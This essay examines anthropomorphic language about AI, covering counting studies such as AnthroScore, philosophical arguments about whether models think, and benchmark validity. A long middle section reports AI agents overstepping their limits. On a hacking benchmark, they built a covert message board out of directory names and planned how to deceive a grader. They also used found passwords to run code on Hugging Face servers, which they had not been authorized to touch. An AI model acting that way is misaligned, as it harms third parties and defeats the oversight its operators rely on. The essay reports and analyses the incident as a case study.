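"Hallucination" has been applied to computer output in both unfavourable and favourable senses. In ordinary and clinical use, a person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there. A 1982 report from the University of Cambridge used the word for cases where a program completely misread a text and gave no sign of error. Its author thought the program would probably do better to produce nothing. In image processing, a 1985 thesis on fingerprints and later work on faces used the word favourably,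 for detail that was literally false but useful. Popular accounts usually start with a 2015 blog post by one of OpenAI's founding members, which makes the word's use in computing seem newer than it is.

Today "hallucination" mostly means that a language model has produced a false statement, such as a reference to an article that does not exist. Developers can count these statements, so "the model hallucinated in 4% of its answers" describes the model's performance. In 2025 the news site TechCrunch ran the headline "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans". People who misremember a reference are not hallucinating, so the comparison makes sense only if the word means "get facts wrong" for both, but it still suggests a mind that sees things that are not there.

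Even the narrow sense of "hallucination" is not consistent enough to support the argument. LaCroix and colleagues describe an invented reference as a statistically likely output, given the model's training data. But their article's glossary translates "hallucination" as output that diverges from the training data's distribution, which is close to the opposite.

The everyday and technical senses of "introspection" are further apart. In everyday language it means looking into one's own mind. Researchers who study language models count a model as introspecting if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a second, stronger model cannot work out, even with access to the first model's training data. Suppose a researcher asks a model which of two holiday offers it would choose, and later presents the offers. If the model predicts its own choices correctly 70% of the time and the stronger model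 predicts them correctly only 60% of the time, the first model seems to have information about itself that the other lacks. That result meets the researchers' definition, but a reader who sees "AI can introspect" in a headline will probably assume the everyday meaning.

LaCroix and colleagues object to how researchers handle this gap. One team explained in a footnote that it used words like "thought" and "metacognition" without implying consciousness or any equivalence between models and people. LaCroix and colleagues argue that such a footnote lets researchers keep the force of a psychological word while disowning what the word normally implies. But their own glossary goes too far the other way by defining introspection as text that resembles a description of internal states, produced by a model that does not access those states. The experiments are meant to test whether a model has such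 access, so a definition can't settle it.

### Innocent and strategic uses

The authors call ordinary flexibility of meaning "innocent polysemy" and contrast it with "strategic polysemy", which they define in two ways that do not quite match. Early in the article, a use is strategic if the speaker intends to convey both senses, either to different audiences or to a single audience while keeping one sense deniable. This can be harmless, as in puns. Later they define it by the wording's foreseeable effect on a mixed audience and the advantage it brings, whether or not the speaker consciously intends to deceive. They call the misleading kind "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", and accept that people can do it unintentionally.

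If intention is required, critics need evidence of what a speaker had in mind, such as letters or drafts, which they rarely have. The name of the field may be the best example of intentional use. According to LaCroix and colleagues, John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 as a provocative label to attract attention and money for a summer workshop and to distinguish his approach from the rival programme of cybernetics.

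If foreseeable effects are enough, the public record might be sufficient evidence. It would have to show that audiences usually take the word in its broad sense, that the speaker had reason to know this and gained from it, and that the speaker fell back on the narrow sense when somebody objected. LaCroix and colleagues' most telling example is the 2022 paper that made chain-of-thought prompting popular. The paper puts "reasoning" in quotation marks in its text and leaves open whether the network was really reasoning, but its title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Far more people will have read the title than the caveat. However, nobody in this example retreats when challenged, because the caveat was there from the start. The article presents retreat as something speakers can do but does not record how often they do it.

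The treatment of caveats is also a problem. According to this account, a researcher who uses "reasoning" without explanation misleads the public, and one who adds a footnote is preserving deniability. If both count as strategic, then any use of the word does, and calling it "strategic" adds little to calling it "likely to mislead".

Comparing a company's documents would be a fairer test. If its advertisement presented its "agent" as a colleague with initiative, and its reply to a regulator described the same product as a loop that calls a language model, that would be good evidence of glosslighting, though it wouldn't show whether anyone had planned it. So far the case for strategic use rests on well-chosen examples. It is easier to argue that these words are likely to mislead, and that argument doesn't depend on whether their use is strategic.

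The words also spread without any plan. LaCroix and colleagues accept that journalists can reasonably treat a term as standard once it appears in research articles. Headlines then make the term familiar, and companies and researchers take it up again. Researchers can measure how far the words have spread by counting how often they are used.

### Hiding the name and guessing the pronoun

A simple count needs a list of suspicious words, and any list will leave some out. AnthroScore, the measure that Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without one. It relies on the fact that English uses "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things. The procedure has three steps:

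1. Find a sentence that mentions the system and hide the mention. "The model struggles with long questions" becomes "____ struggles with long questions".
2. Have a language model called RoBERTa, whose training consisted of filling in missing words, compute how likely each word is to fill the gap. Add up the probabilities of the human pronouns, then those of the non-human ones.
3. Divide the human total by the non-human total and take the natural logarithm.

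The score is A = ln(P human / P non-human). If RoBERTa gives the human pronouns a total probability of 0.30 and the non-human ones 0.10, the ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1. For a plainer sentence, the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.40, which gives a ratio of 0.125 and a score of about −2.1. The two probabilities do not add up to 1 because other words could also fill the gap. A score of 0 means both kinds of pronoun are equally likely. A text's score is the average over its sentences, so a text with just these two would score about −0.5.

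The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical. A sentence scores 1.1 if "she" is three times as likely as "it", and −1.1 if "it" is three times as likely as "she".

Cheng and colleagues checked the measure against human judgment. Two of them labelled 400 sentences as anthropomorphic or not, without seeing the scores. After two rounds they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The sentences they called anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. The average was only −3.28 in the randomly chosen sentences, and at that score a non-human pronoun is about 27 times as likely as a human one. Most technical sentences therefore treat the system as a thing, and the findings concern differences among mostly non-anthropomorphic sentences.

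The researchers then applied AnthroScore to the abstracts of 601,964 computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023, and to 55,185 abstracts from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose members work on language technology. They looked for eight common words for technical objects, including "model", "system" and "algorithm". Average scores rose in both collections, and papers about language models scored higher than others. Of the ten largest fields in the first collection, only machine learning showed a significant rise of its own, so some of the overall trend comes from machine learning papers making up a larger share of the collection.

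The researchers also scored the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited these papers. The news text scored higher than the abstracts in all ten of the largest fields, which fits the idea that human wording increases as research reaches the public. But the news scores did not rise significantly over time.

### Newer counts

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, extended the series to papers from 2023 and 2024. They simplified the measure by counting an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above 0. By this count, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024 in computer science, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers that mention large language models. The exact levels are doubtful because the article's graph has an axis that ends at 30%,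 but the text and graph both show the increase. Longer abstracts are also more likely to contain such a sentence.

In the ACL collection, papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems had the highest shares of human wording. These fields include researchers who examine what goes on inside models or worry about the models' effects.

In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) had three students label every claim in about 600 abstracts from the ACL's 2022 conference and in 49 news articles from the BBC, the *New York Times* and the technology site The Register. Two students labelled each text, and an academic made the final decision. "We trained the model" counted as not anthropomorphic. "The model learnt" counted as ambiguous, because an expert would read it as a metaphor but a lay reader might not. "The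 model understands" counted as explicitly anthropomorphic.

| | Research abstracts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with ambiguous wording | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Claims with explicit wording | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Texts with at least one claim of either kind | 64% | 88% |
| Texts with at least one explicit claim | 12.6% | 46.9% |

The article's summary gives 74% of abstracts instead of 64%, but its detailed counts add up to 64%. Much of the gap between 64% of abstracts and 88% of news articles comes from length, so it is not strong evidence that journalists humanize AI more than researchers do. The news articles contained about 15 claims each and the abstracts about 6, and the two kinds of text used human wording in a similar share of their claims (22.7% and 24.5%). The main difference was that explicit human wording was two and a half times as common in the news. That figure is approximate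 because the sample had only 49 articles from two months of 2023.

In a much larger study, Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University and two colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of online news from 20 countries. They looked for "AI" and "ChatGPT" together with verbs for mental activity, such as "needs", "learns", "means" and "understands". Draisey (2026) reports in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* that these combinations were less common than the team had expected from earlier research and opinion pieces. Many were also not anthropomorphic in context. For example, "AI needs more electricity" states a requirement, as "the car needs petrol" does, and "AI means fewer jobs" describes a consequence.

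Bender and Inie would disagree about the electricity example. They list "AI systems need more and more power every year" among phrases that hide the people who build and run the systems. The sentence can hide those people without suggesting that AI has a mind, so the disagreement is about which effect of the wording to count.

The same distinction explains why other studies of news find so much more human-like language. According to notes on the study *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, 45.5% of news articles centred on language models presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8% did so in explicitly mental terms. Because articles centred on language models made up 9.2% of AI coverage, these explicitly mental descriptions appeared in about 0.8% of all the articles. The verbs that Cheng and colleagues list as most typical of high-scoring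 news sentences also describe actions: "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool". Journalists seem to describe AI as acting by itself much more often than they describe it as thinking.

### What word counts miss

The meaning of a word depends on the sentence around it, and automatic measures handle this badly. One news sentence in Cheng and colleagues' collection begins "Large language models don't actually think" and adds that they make things up. The sentence warns readers against attributing a mind to the models, but lecture slides from Stanford University give it an AnthroScore of 1.9, which means that RoBERTa rated a human pronoun almost seven times as likely as a non-human one. The score reflects how much a sentence resembles sentences about people, so a sentence denying that a model thinks can score as high as one claiming that it does.

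Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025), in *AnthroSet*, tested AnthroScore on 600 sentences that they had labelled by hand. They found that it often hides too much of a sentence before scoring it, so some human wording isn't counted. In a sentence about "conscious AI systems", it hides the whole phrase, including "conscious", and scores the rest. It can also hide role names such as "assistant".

The measure also misses familiar metaphors. RoBERTa was trained on ordinary English, in which people already write that computers "learn" and "remember", so it may assign a high probability to the word "it" before such verbs. Cheng and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound. That may be right for familiar metaphors, but sentences like the denial above inflate the figures.

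AnthroScore results are hard to combine with those of hand labelling. When Shardlow and colleagues ran AnthroScore on abstracts that people had labelled, the correlation was only 0.19. Programs trained on those labels reached between 0.43 and 0.52 on the same abstracts. The trained programs had an advantage in this comparison, and the researchers set AnthroScore to search only for names of language models, which many abstracts may not contain. But a correlation of 0.19 is too weak to justify treating a rise in the score as a rise in what human readers would call anthropomorphic.

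Human readers are also an unreliable standard. In one set of Lonke and colleagues' sentences, agreement (kappa) between two annotators with training in linguistics was only 0.39. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers excluded every sentence that either annotator had marked as inconclusive. In a second set, with more borderline sentences, the figures were 0.22 and 0.60. People agree fairly well on clear cases such as "the model believes" but disagree on the many borderline ones, which include much technical writing.

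Counting the human words applied to an AI system cannot show whether the writer believed the system thinks or feels. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) cites a study of news websites that separated "anthropomorphism of convenience", which describes a system's behaviour in non-technical terms, from a genuine projection of thought and feeling onto it. A writer could mean "the chatbot knows your name" in either way. Counting also gives that sentence equal weight whether it appears in a headline or the fifteenth paragraph.

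People can also think of a model in human terms without using human words. Ibrahim and Cheng call the terminology the tip of the iceberg. One of their examples is testing models with exams written for people. A researcher can report that "the model answered 85% of the questions correctly" and still assume that the score means what it would for a student.

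## Whether "thinks", "understands" and "reasons" can be true of a model

Counting the human-like words in descriptions of AI shows how common they are, but not whether they are wrong. A description is inaccurate only if it is false or implies something false, and either can happen without the other. "My phone thinks I'm in Leeds" is probably false, but it misleads nobody. "The chatbot remembers your birthday" may be true, in the sense that the program stores the date and uses it, and still suggest that somebody cares about the day. Assessing a mental word therefore means asking what would make it true and what else a reader will take from it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree sharply about the first question.

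### The case that the words are false

Bender's main argument is a thought experiment that she and Alexander Koller published in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers in one islander's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot work out a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that meaning connects words to something outside language, so a system that learns only from words cannot learn what they mean, however fluent it becomes.

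If Bender and Inie are right, writers would have to give up many more words than "thinks". They write that "AI" does not make "mistakes" and "does not actually answer your questions". Presumably they object to "mistake" because only something trying to get an answer right can make one. The Associated Press's rule against giving AI systems human characteristics reflects a milder version of this view.

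Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, is more cautious in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022). When a model answers "Neil Armstrong" to the question of who first walked on the Moon, it has supplied the words most likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. Shanahan thinks the model alone doesn't really know or believe anything about the Moon, because it can't compare its words with the world and correct them. He thinks "believes" comes closer to being true of a larger system that contains the model and can look things up, or has a camera and a body. He also accepts "knows" as convenient shorthand, as long as people remember that it is shorthand.

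Critics reply that saying a model "only predicts words" doesn't explain how it predicts them. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind and Cambridge, discusses this kind of dismissal as the "just an X-ism" fallacy in *Are Chatbots Conscious?*, an episode of the podcast Prosthetic Gods. One could dismiss a brain in the same way, as just cells passing signals.

The octopus analogy is also out of date, because developers now train models on images as well as text, and on tasks where a program runs the model's code or checks its answer. This training gives models a connection, though a narrow one, to something outside language. An agent, meaning a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools such as a command line, can try a command, receive an error message and try another. By Shanahan's own standard, "it found out that the file was missing" describes that agent better than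 it would have described a chatbot in 2022. Current models also give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. Bender can answer that such advice doesn't prove understanding, but then the bear example is no longer a test of understanding.

### The case that prediction is enough

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when mental words are useful. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physical parts, from what its designer built it to do, or from what it ought to believe and want given its situation, assuming that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. People use the third method when they predict a chess program's next move. They assume that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, rather than studying its circuits, and they are usually right. Dennett thought that if this method predicts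 a thing's behaviour reliably and across many situations, the thing has beliefs, and there is no deeper fact to discover about whether it does.

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke applies a similar argument to current systems. He points out that models learn from human text and that developers then deliberately train them to have a personality, so we should expect human-like behaviour. He thinks treating an agent as human-like is the better way to predict what it will do.

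Ned Block published the classic objection in 1981. He described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour and looks up each line. We could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent person, but all the intelligence would belong to whoever wrote the replies. How a system works inside therefore seems to matter. Dennett's defenders answer that nobody could build such a machine because there are far too many possible conversations to store, so any real system that copes with so many situations must do something cleverer than look up its answers.

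That defence works against the imaginary machine, but it doesn't show that human comparisons predict a given model's behaviour well, and sometimes they predict it badly. The small maze models described earlier could solve complex mazes but failed when the start and goal were in open space. A person who can solve a complex maze can also cross an open space. If prediction justifies using a mental word, someone has to check the predictions, even those that seem obvious.

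### Taking the words literally, or defining them

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that systems such as ChatGPT literally understand, know, believe, want and intend. They start from things everybody can observe, for example that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from the machinery or a theory of mind. Then they follow the ordinary connections between mental words. On their view, something that regularly answers a question correctly knows the answer, whoever knows something believes it, and whoever acts does so with an intention. False answers and bad plans don't refute this, since people produce both too. Cappelen and Dever deliberately leave out consciousness, so their claim is compatible with a system that feels nothing.

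To reject the argument, a sceptic has to say which of these everyday sentences is false. Bender and Inie reject the first one. Someone who accepts it can still object to the later steps, because they rest on connections that hold in people but may not hold in models. For example, a person who changes an answer on a professor's advice can normally report having done so, while models often follow a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. If a model can answer without knowing why it gave that answer, other connections may also fail in models, so each one needs its own evidence.

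Cappelen and Dever also argue that people differ greatly in their bodies and senses, so it would be discriminatory to make any particular body or sense a condition for having a mind. Bender and Katz (2026) object strongly to this kind of comparison, criticising an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas that likened language models to Deafblind people. They argue that such an analogy can't show that a model has an inner life, and that it dehumanises Deafblind people by comparing them, because of their disability, with something that plainly isn't human. Only the first objection bears on whether "thinks" or "understands" can be true of a model. Helen Keller's case shows that a mind can do without sight and hearing, but it doesn't follow that everything without them might have a mind.

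A more modest proposal is to allow the words but require writers to define them. An abstract quoted in part in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* argues that any empirical discussion of human attributes in these systems needs "explicit measurement criteria", and that assuming in advance that a model has or lacks such attributes leads to circular or uninformative conclusions. The paper suggests that experimenters start by assuming that language models are not unique. It also proves that the video game *Age of Empires II* is Turing complete, which means that the game could in principle carry out any computation, including a language model's. The point is presumably that if a model understands because of what it computes, the game could also understand by running the same computation.

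A researcher can make the claim that a model "understands pencil prices" testable by defining it as three abilities: the model gives the right price when somebody changes the pack size, still does so when somebody rewords the question, and asks for any missing figure. A definition can also refer to a mechanism. For example, "The model settled on its answer early" is clear if it means that the answer stayed the same when researchers cut the reasoning short after a third of the text.

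An article can define "understands", but people will repeat the word without the definition. It is also easy to define a word so loosely that it is true of almost anything. If understanding prices only means giving the right price, a pocket calculator understands them. An honest definition has to cover what readers will rely on when they see the word. A shopkeeper who reads that a model understands prices, for example, will expect it to handle a new discount.

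Defining the word at least turns the disagreement into one that evidence can help settle. For most sentences about AI, this is the most useful of these proposals, because Bender, Dennett and Cappelen could all agree on whether the model asked for the missing figure.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

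The theorem is true, so this performance is about as certain as any can be. It also shows that the system can do more than repeat what it has read, because there was no proof anywhere to repeat. And it avoids the problem with the pencil sums, where faulty working led to the right price, because Lean checks the working itself.

But a finished proof doesn't show how anyone found it, because mathematicians leave out their dead ends. A second version of this proof, which appeared on 25 November, has only 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the length of the first. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein that confirmed both versions. Neither version shows whether Claude followed a plan or tried thousands of routes until one worked. The division of labour is also unclear. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent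 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Saying that "Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis" therefore leaves out Alpöge's contribution.

It is now hard to deny that Claude reasons, if the word means producing long chains of valid steps to conclusions nobody had reached before. If the word also requires producing those steps the way a mathematician does, the proof is no evidence either way.

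However, the proof is a weaker answer to Bender than it looks. Her octopus fails because it has no access to the world outside the messages, but a Lean proof doesn't need that access because its correctness depends only on its form. The behavior of agents on real computers is a better test of her argument, because their commands have effects and other people own the machines.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

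An unplanned test of this kind took place in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Its creators estimate that some 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they shared a store of software packages in which they could create directories. On 8 July, one agent with an impossible task created a directory whose name was a request for help.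 Other agents found it and replied through directory names of their own. About 1,200 agents eventually used the directories as a message board.

Within hours they had worked out the formula that generates the flags, so any of them could have submitted the right one. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they reasoned as if it were settled that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained another way. They called agents that had already seen their flag "poisoned". Over the next days, much of the activity on the board was about how to deceive this grader. On 10 July an agent found working passwords for Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on its servers. About 700 took part, mostly to look for clues about how the grader worked.

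OpenAI had never switched that check on. According to METR, the agents could have had full marks simply by handing in the flags.

METR acknowledges that much of this rests on AI-written analysis. Nobody could read so many transcripts in six days, so the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. They noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents in the transcripts were. OpenAI also limited the number of verbatim excerpts from the reasoning, so the report paraphrases many passages. In several of them, "[Excitement]" replaces the agent's own words. The evidence for the events themselves is stronger, because the messages survive and Hugging Face published its own timeline.

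### Civilizations, swarms and tools

Three days after METR's report, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story for a general audience in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026). He describes "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell at OpenAI between May and July, the second of which attacked Hugging Face. He calls two important agents Philip and Alexander, after the kings of Macedon, and describes agents as wanting things, feeling time pass and sacrificing themselves.

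Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, called the essay "dangerously misleading" the next day. Marcus (2026) found the essay well written but used Seth's phrase in his title, *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Seth worried that such language could draw attention away from OpenAI's lax testing arrangements and could lead people to conclude that the agents are conscious and deserve rights. He had already argued in an opinion piece for The Nerve that people who wrongly credit AI with consciousness might give up the ability to control it, or even to switch it off, "for no good reason at all".

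In Wharton's *Are We Building Sentient Machines?*, Seth explains that "intelligence is about doing", while consciousness is about feeling. This distinction helps to sort Patel's vocabulary. "Felt" and "giddy with excitement" describe feeling, and the only support for them in METR's findings is that agents wrote things like "OH MY GOD!". "Coordinated", "discovered" and "assumed" mainly describe doing. Seth himself treats the agents as acting when he writes that they "did unexpectedly bad things".

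The complaint about responsibility applies less well to Patel than to some of his imitators. Patel writes early in his essay that OpenAI's training is sloppy and that the company accidentally gives its models impossible tasks. The economist Christian Catalini, whom Gizmodo also quotes, wanted attention on the race between companies and wrote that "the model did not want to escape". He may be right about the race, but he gives no more evidence for this claim about what went on inside the model than Patel gives for the opposite claim.

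In an addendum to the essay, Patel defended his wording on Dennett's grounds, without naming him. He saw no value in avoiding the language of intention for behaviour that is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". The strongest support for this is that hundreds of agents broke into a company's servers to learn about a check that nobody was running, when they could have submitted their flags and finished. "The agents believed that a grader would read their transcripts" explains this in one sentence. A writer could avoid "believed" by saying that the agents' outputs consistently treated the check as real, but this longer phrase explains the same behaviour and means much the same thing.

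"Civilization" is harder to defend. The word has some basis, since METR documents habits that spread by imitation. One agent set up a personal inbox because the main list had grown too long, another copied the idea, and soon inboxes were common. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures, and agents that arrived later did the same. But "civilization" also suggests a society that has its own purposes and would continue if left alone. The agents METR studied were mostly trying to pass a test, and activity on the board collapsed when a large share of the runs stopped at once on 12 July. The evidence supports saying that a few hundred agents developed shared working practices over four days.

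Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who also works at Google DeepMind, published her post a day before Patel's essay, though she is often cited as another of his critics. She was answering the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that the agents showed self-sacrificing altruism and were "suiciding" for the swarm. Hurley (2026) records in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* that Kasirzadeh asked the field to stay "scientific and mathematical and philosophically rigorous" and to drop loaded terms such as "suicide" for an agent's shutdown. That word needs particular care because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. When one run ends, the model's parameters are unchanged and hundreds of copies carry on, so anyone calling this suicide would have to explain what died.

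On 1 September, Shevlin warned of the opposite error, the "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". Models act in many human-like ways, he wrote, so people who think of them purely as tools will take them to be more passive and less capable than they are. Hurley presents this as directly opposed to Kasirzadeh's post, but the two are easier to reconcile than she suggests, since one can refuse to call a shutdown a suicide and still expect agents to look for a way around an obstacle. Hurley is more persuasive when she argues that a person's employer doesn't predict which side they take, since Shevlin and Kasirzadeh have the same employer. Still, a handful of social media posts can't establish much of a pattern either way.

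### One event in three vocabularies

Both the agents and commentators used the word "sacrifice". One of the agents' plans was to replace an impossible target program with an easier one they had made. To test whether this could work, an agent had to crash its own target. If the replacement then failed to load, the agent could not get the original back and would almost certainly fail its task. METR calls such attempts self-risking experiments.

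An agent called KAM1196A agreed to an experiment, writing that "we should obey collective". Later it tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its commitment, arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and so had no score to lose, while the result could "save hundreds". In its reasoning, KAM1196A then weighed the remaining budget against fairness and the value to others, and ended with "We'll honor." METR's investigators did not confirm whether it went through with the experiment.

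| | Mechanical | Functional | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The event** | A program repeatedly ran a language model on a text made up of the task, the model's earlier output and messages from a shared directory. After a new message entered the text, the model produced words in favour of the experiment. | An agent working for a passing score had agreed to a test that would probably cost it that score, then delayed. After another agent argued that the score was already lost and that others would benefit, it decided to go ahead. | KAM1196A promised to lay down its life for the group. Its courage failed, but a comrade appealed to its honour and it kept its word. |
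| **What it predicts** | Very little, unless somebody runs the model again. | Agents agree more readily when they have little to lose. | Agents stand by the group even when it costs them a great deal. |
| **What it implies** | Any other message might have done as well. | Something in the system compares costs and benefits. | The agent feared death and felt bound by honour. |
| **What it leaves out** | Why this message made a difference. | How the comparison works, and why benefits to others count. | That the stake was a test score, and that nobody knows whether the experiment happened. |

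The functional and human versions make different predictions, so METR's other cases can help us choose between them. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget, and several volunteers noted that they were poisoned anyway. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, 49903, had prepared a script to send the board information about the grader once its run was over. It then estimated the risk to its own task, decided that the experiment wasn't worth it and deleted the script minutes before submitting. This behaviour matches the functional version's predictions and is far from heroic.

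Even agents that still had a score to lose helped one another. Some set up similar scripts even though a malfunction could have made those agents fail, and their own runs would end before any information came back. METR also found no sign of agents free-riding on others' work. An AI model labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack, and found an interest in the grader in 97 cases and a wish to help peers or the group in 21. Concern for their own scores alone would not account for those 21, so "helped the others at some risk to itself" is a fair description of some agents. The labels are rough, and they depend on written reasoning, which can leave out what actually motivated a model.

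None of the three versions mentions OpenAI. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain the helpfulness better than altruism. The company had also learned in early July that agents had gained administrator access to the package store. It switched to a fresh copy and restarted the experiments on 7 July, and the main message board appeared the next day.

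To prevent this kind of omission, Bender and Inie recommend describing a system by what people build it or use it to do, and naming those people as the ones who act. "OpenAI ran thousands of hacking agents on a shared package store" follows this rule, and most accounts of the incident need to say it. But the rule doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI built or used the agents for that purpose, and no person picked the target. To report who found the passwords, a writer has to make an agent the subject of the verb.

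Shevlin's warning has practical consequences here. Picturing agents as a thousand contractors, many with impossible assignments and all paid by results, would lead an engineer to ask on the first day whether they could leave notes for one another in directory names. An engineer who regards them as tools has little reason to ask. But the contractor picture also misleads. Agents often wrote that the attack went beyond their task, as in "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and METR found one that refused to take part for that reason. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined in. Nobody would expect a tool to make such remarks, but most people would expect contractors who made them to refuse more often.

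## How a benchmark score becomes a claim about ability

A researcher who has defined "understands pencil prices" still has to test for it, and someone then has to describe the result in words. Suppose a company writes 200 problems about the price of pencils, and its model gets 160 right. The company reports a score of 80% on PencilBench, "a benchmark of mathematical reasoning", and mentions that a group of ten-year-olds averaged 70%. A news site runs the headline "AI now reasons better than children". Nobody has lied, but the headline depends on how the company chose the problems, marked the answers, averaged the results, picked the children and named the test, and most readers will see none of those choices.

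### What the test measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can measure directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their criteria to language models. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models' PencilBench scores correlated more closely with their reading scores than with their scores on other maths tests, "mathematical reasoning" would be the wrong name for what the benchmark measures.

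In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how much evidence of this kind benchmark makers provide. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed them down with keywords and a language model. A team of 29 experts then reviewed the 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

| Stage | What the article does | Share of 445 |
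|---|---|---|
| Name | Defines the ability in question | 78.2% |
| Tasks | Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Tasks | Picks at least some problems at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Scoring rule | Requires an exact match with the answer key, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Average | Gives a margin of error or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Human baseline | Compares models with people | 32.4% |
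| Claim | Offers evidence that the benchmark measures the ability | 53.4% |

Experts disagree about nearly half of the definitions counted in the 78.2%, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. A benchmark can still be valid even if its makers never argue that it is. The reviewers' judgments were also not very consistent. When two of them read the same article, their agreement (kappa) averaged only 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

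Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and consider it a generally valid measure of how well models solve such problems. But solving them takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, and the score doesn't show which of these failed. Models also did markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests contamination, meaning that the original problems or close copies of them were in the training data. Developers can cause a similar problem in good faith by keeping whichever methods raise the score on a popular benchmark. A score of 80% therefore supports the claim that a model solves 80% of GSM8K, but it is weaker evidence that the model solves 80% of school maths problems. The claim that the model can reason logically needs other evidence.

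Exams written for people are biased in their choice of problems. The AIME, an American maths competition that many developers use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

The scoring rule can make a score too low or too high. A program that looks for an exact match with "$1.60" will reject "160 cents". Multiple choice tends to raise scores: a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options will average 70%. Sometimes the benchmark itself has errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviews other people's benchmarks. Of the eight covered in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch graded one as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information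 to judge the other four.

### How much of a score is chance

The 200 pencil problems are a sample from all the pencil problems the company could have written. A different 200 would have given a slightly different score. For a model that answers a proportion p of n randomly chosen questions correctly, the standard error (the typical size of this variation) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For PencilBench that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 5.5 points. A score of 80% is therefore compatible with a true success rate from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

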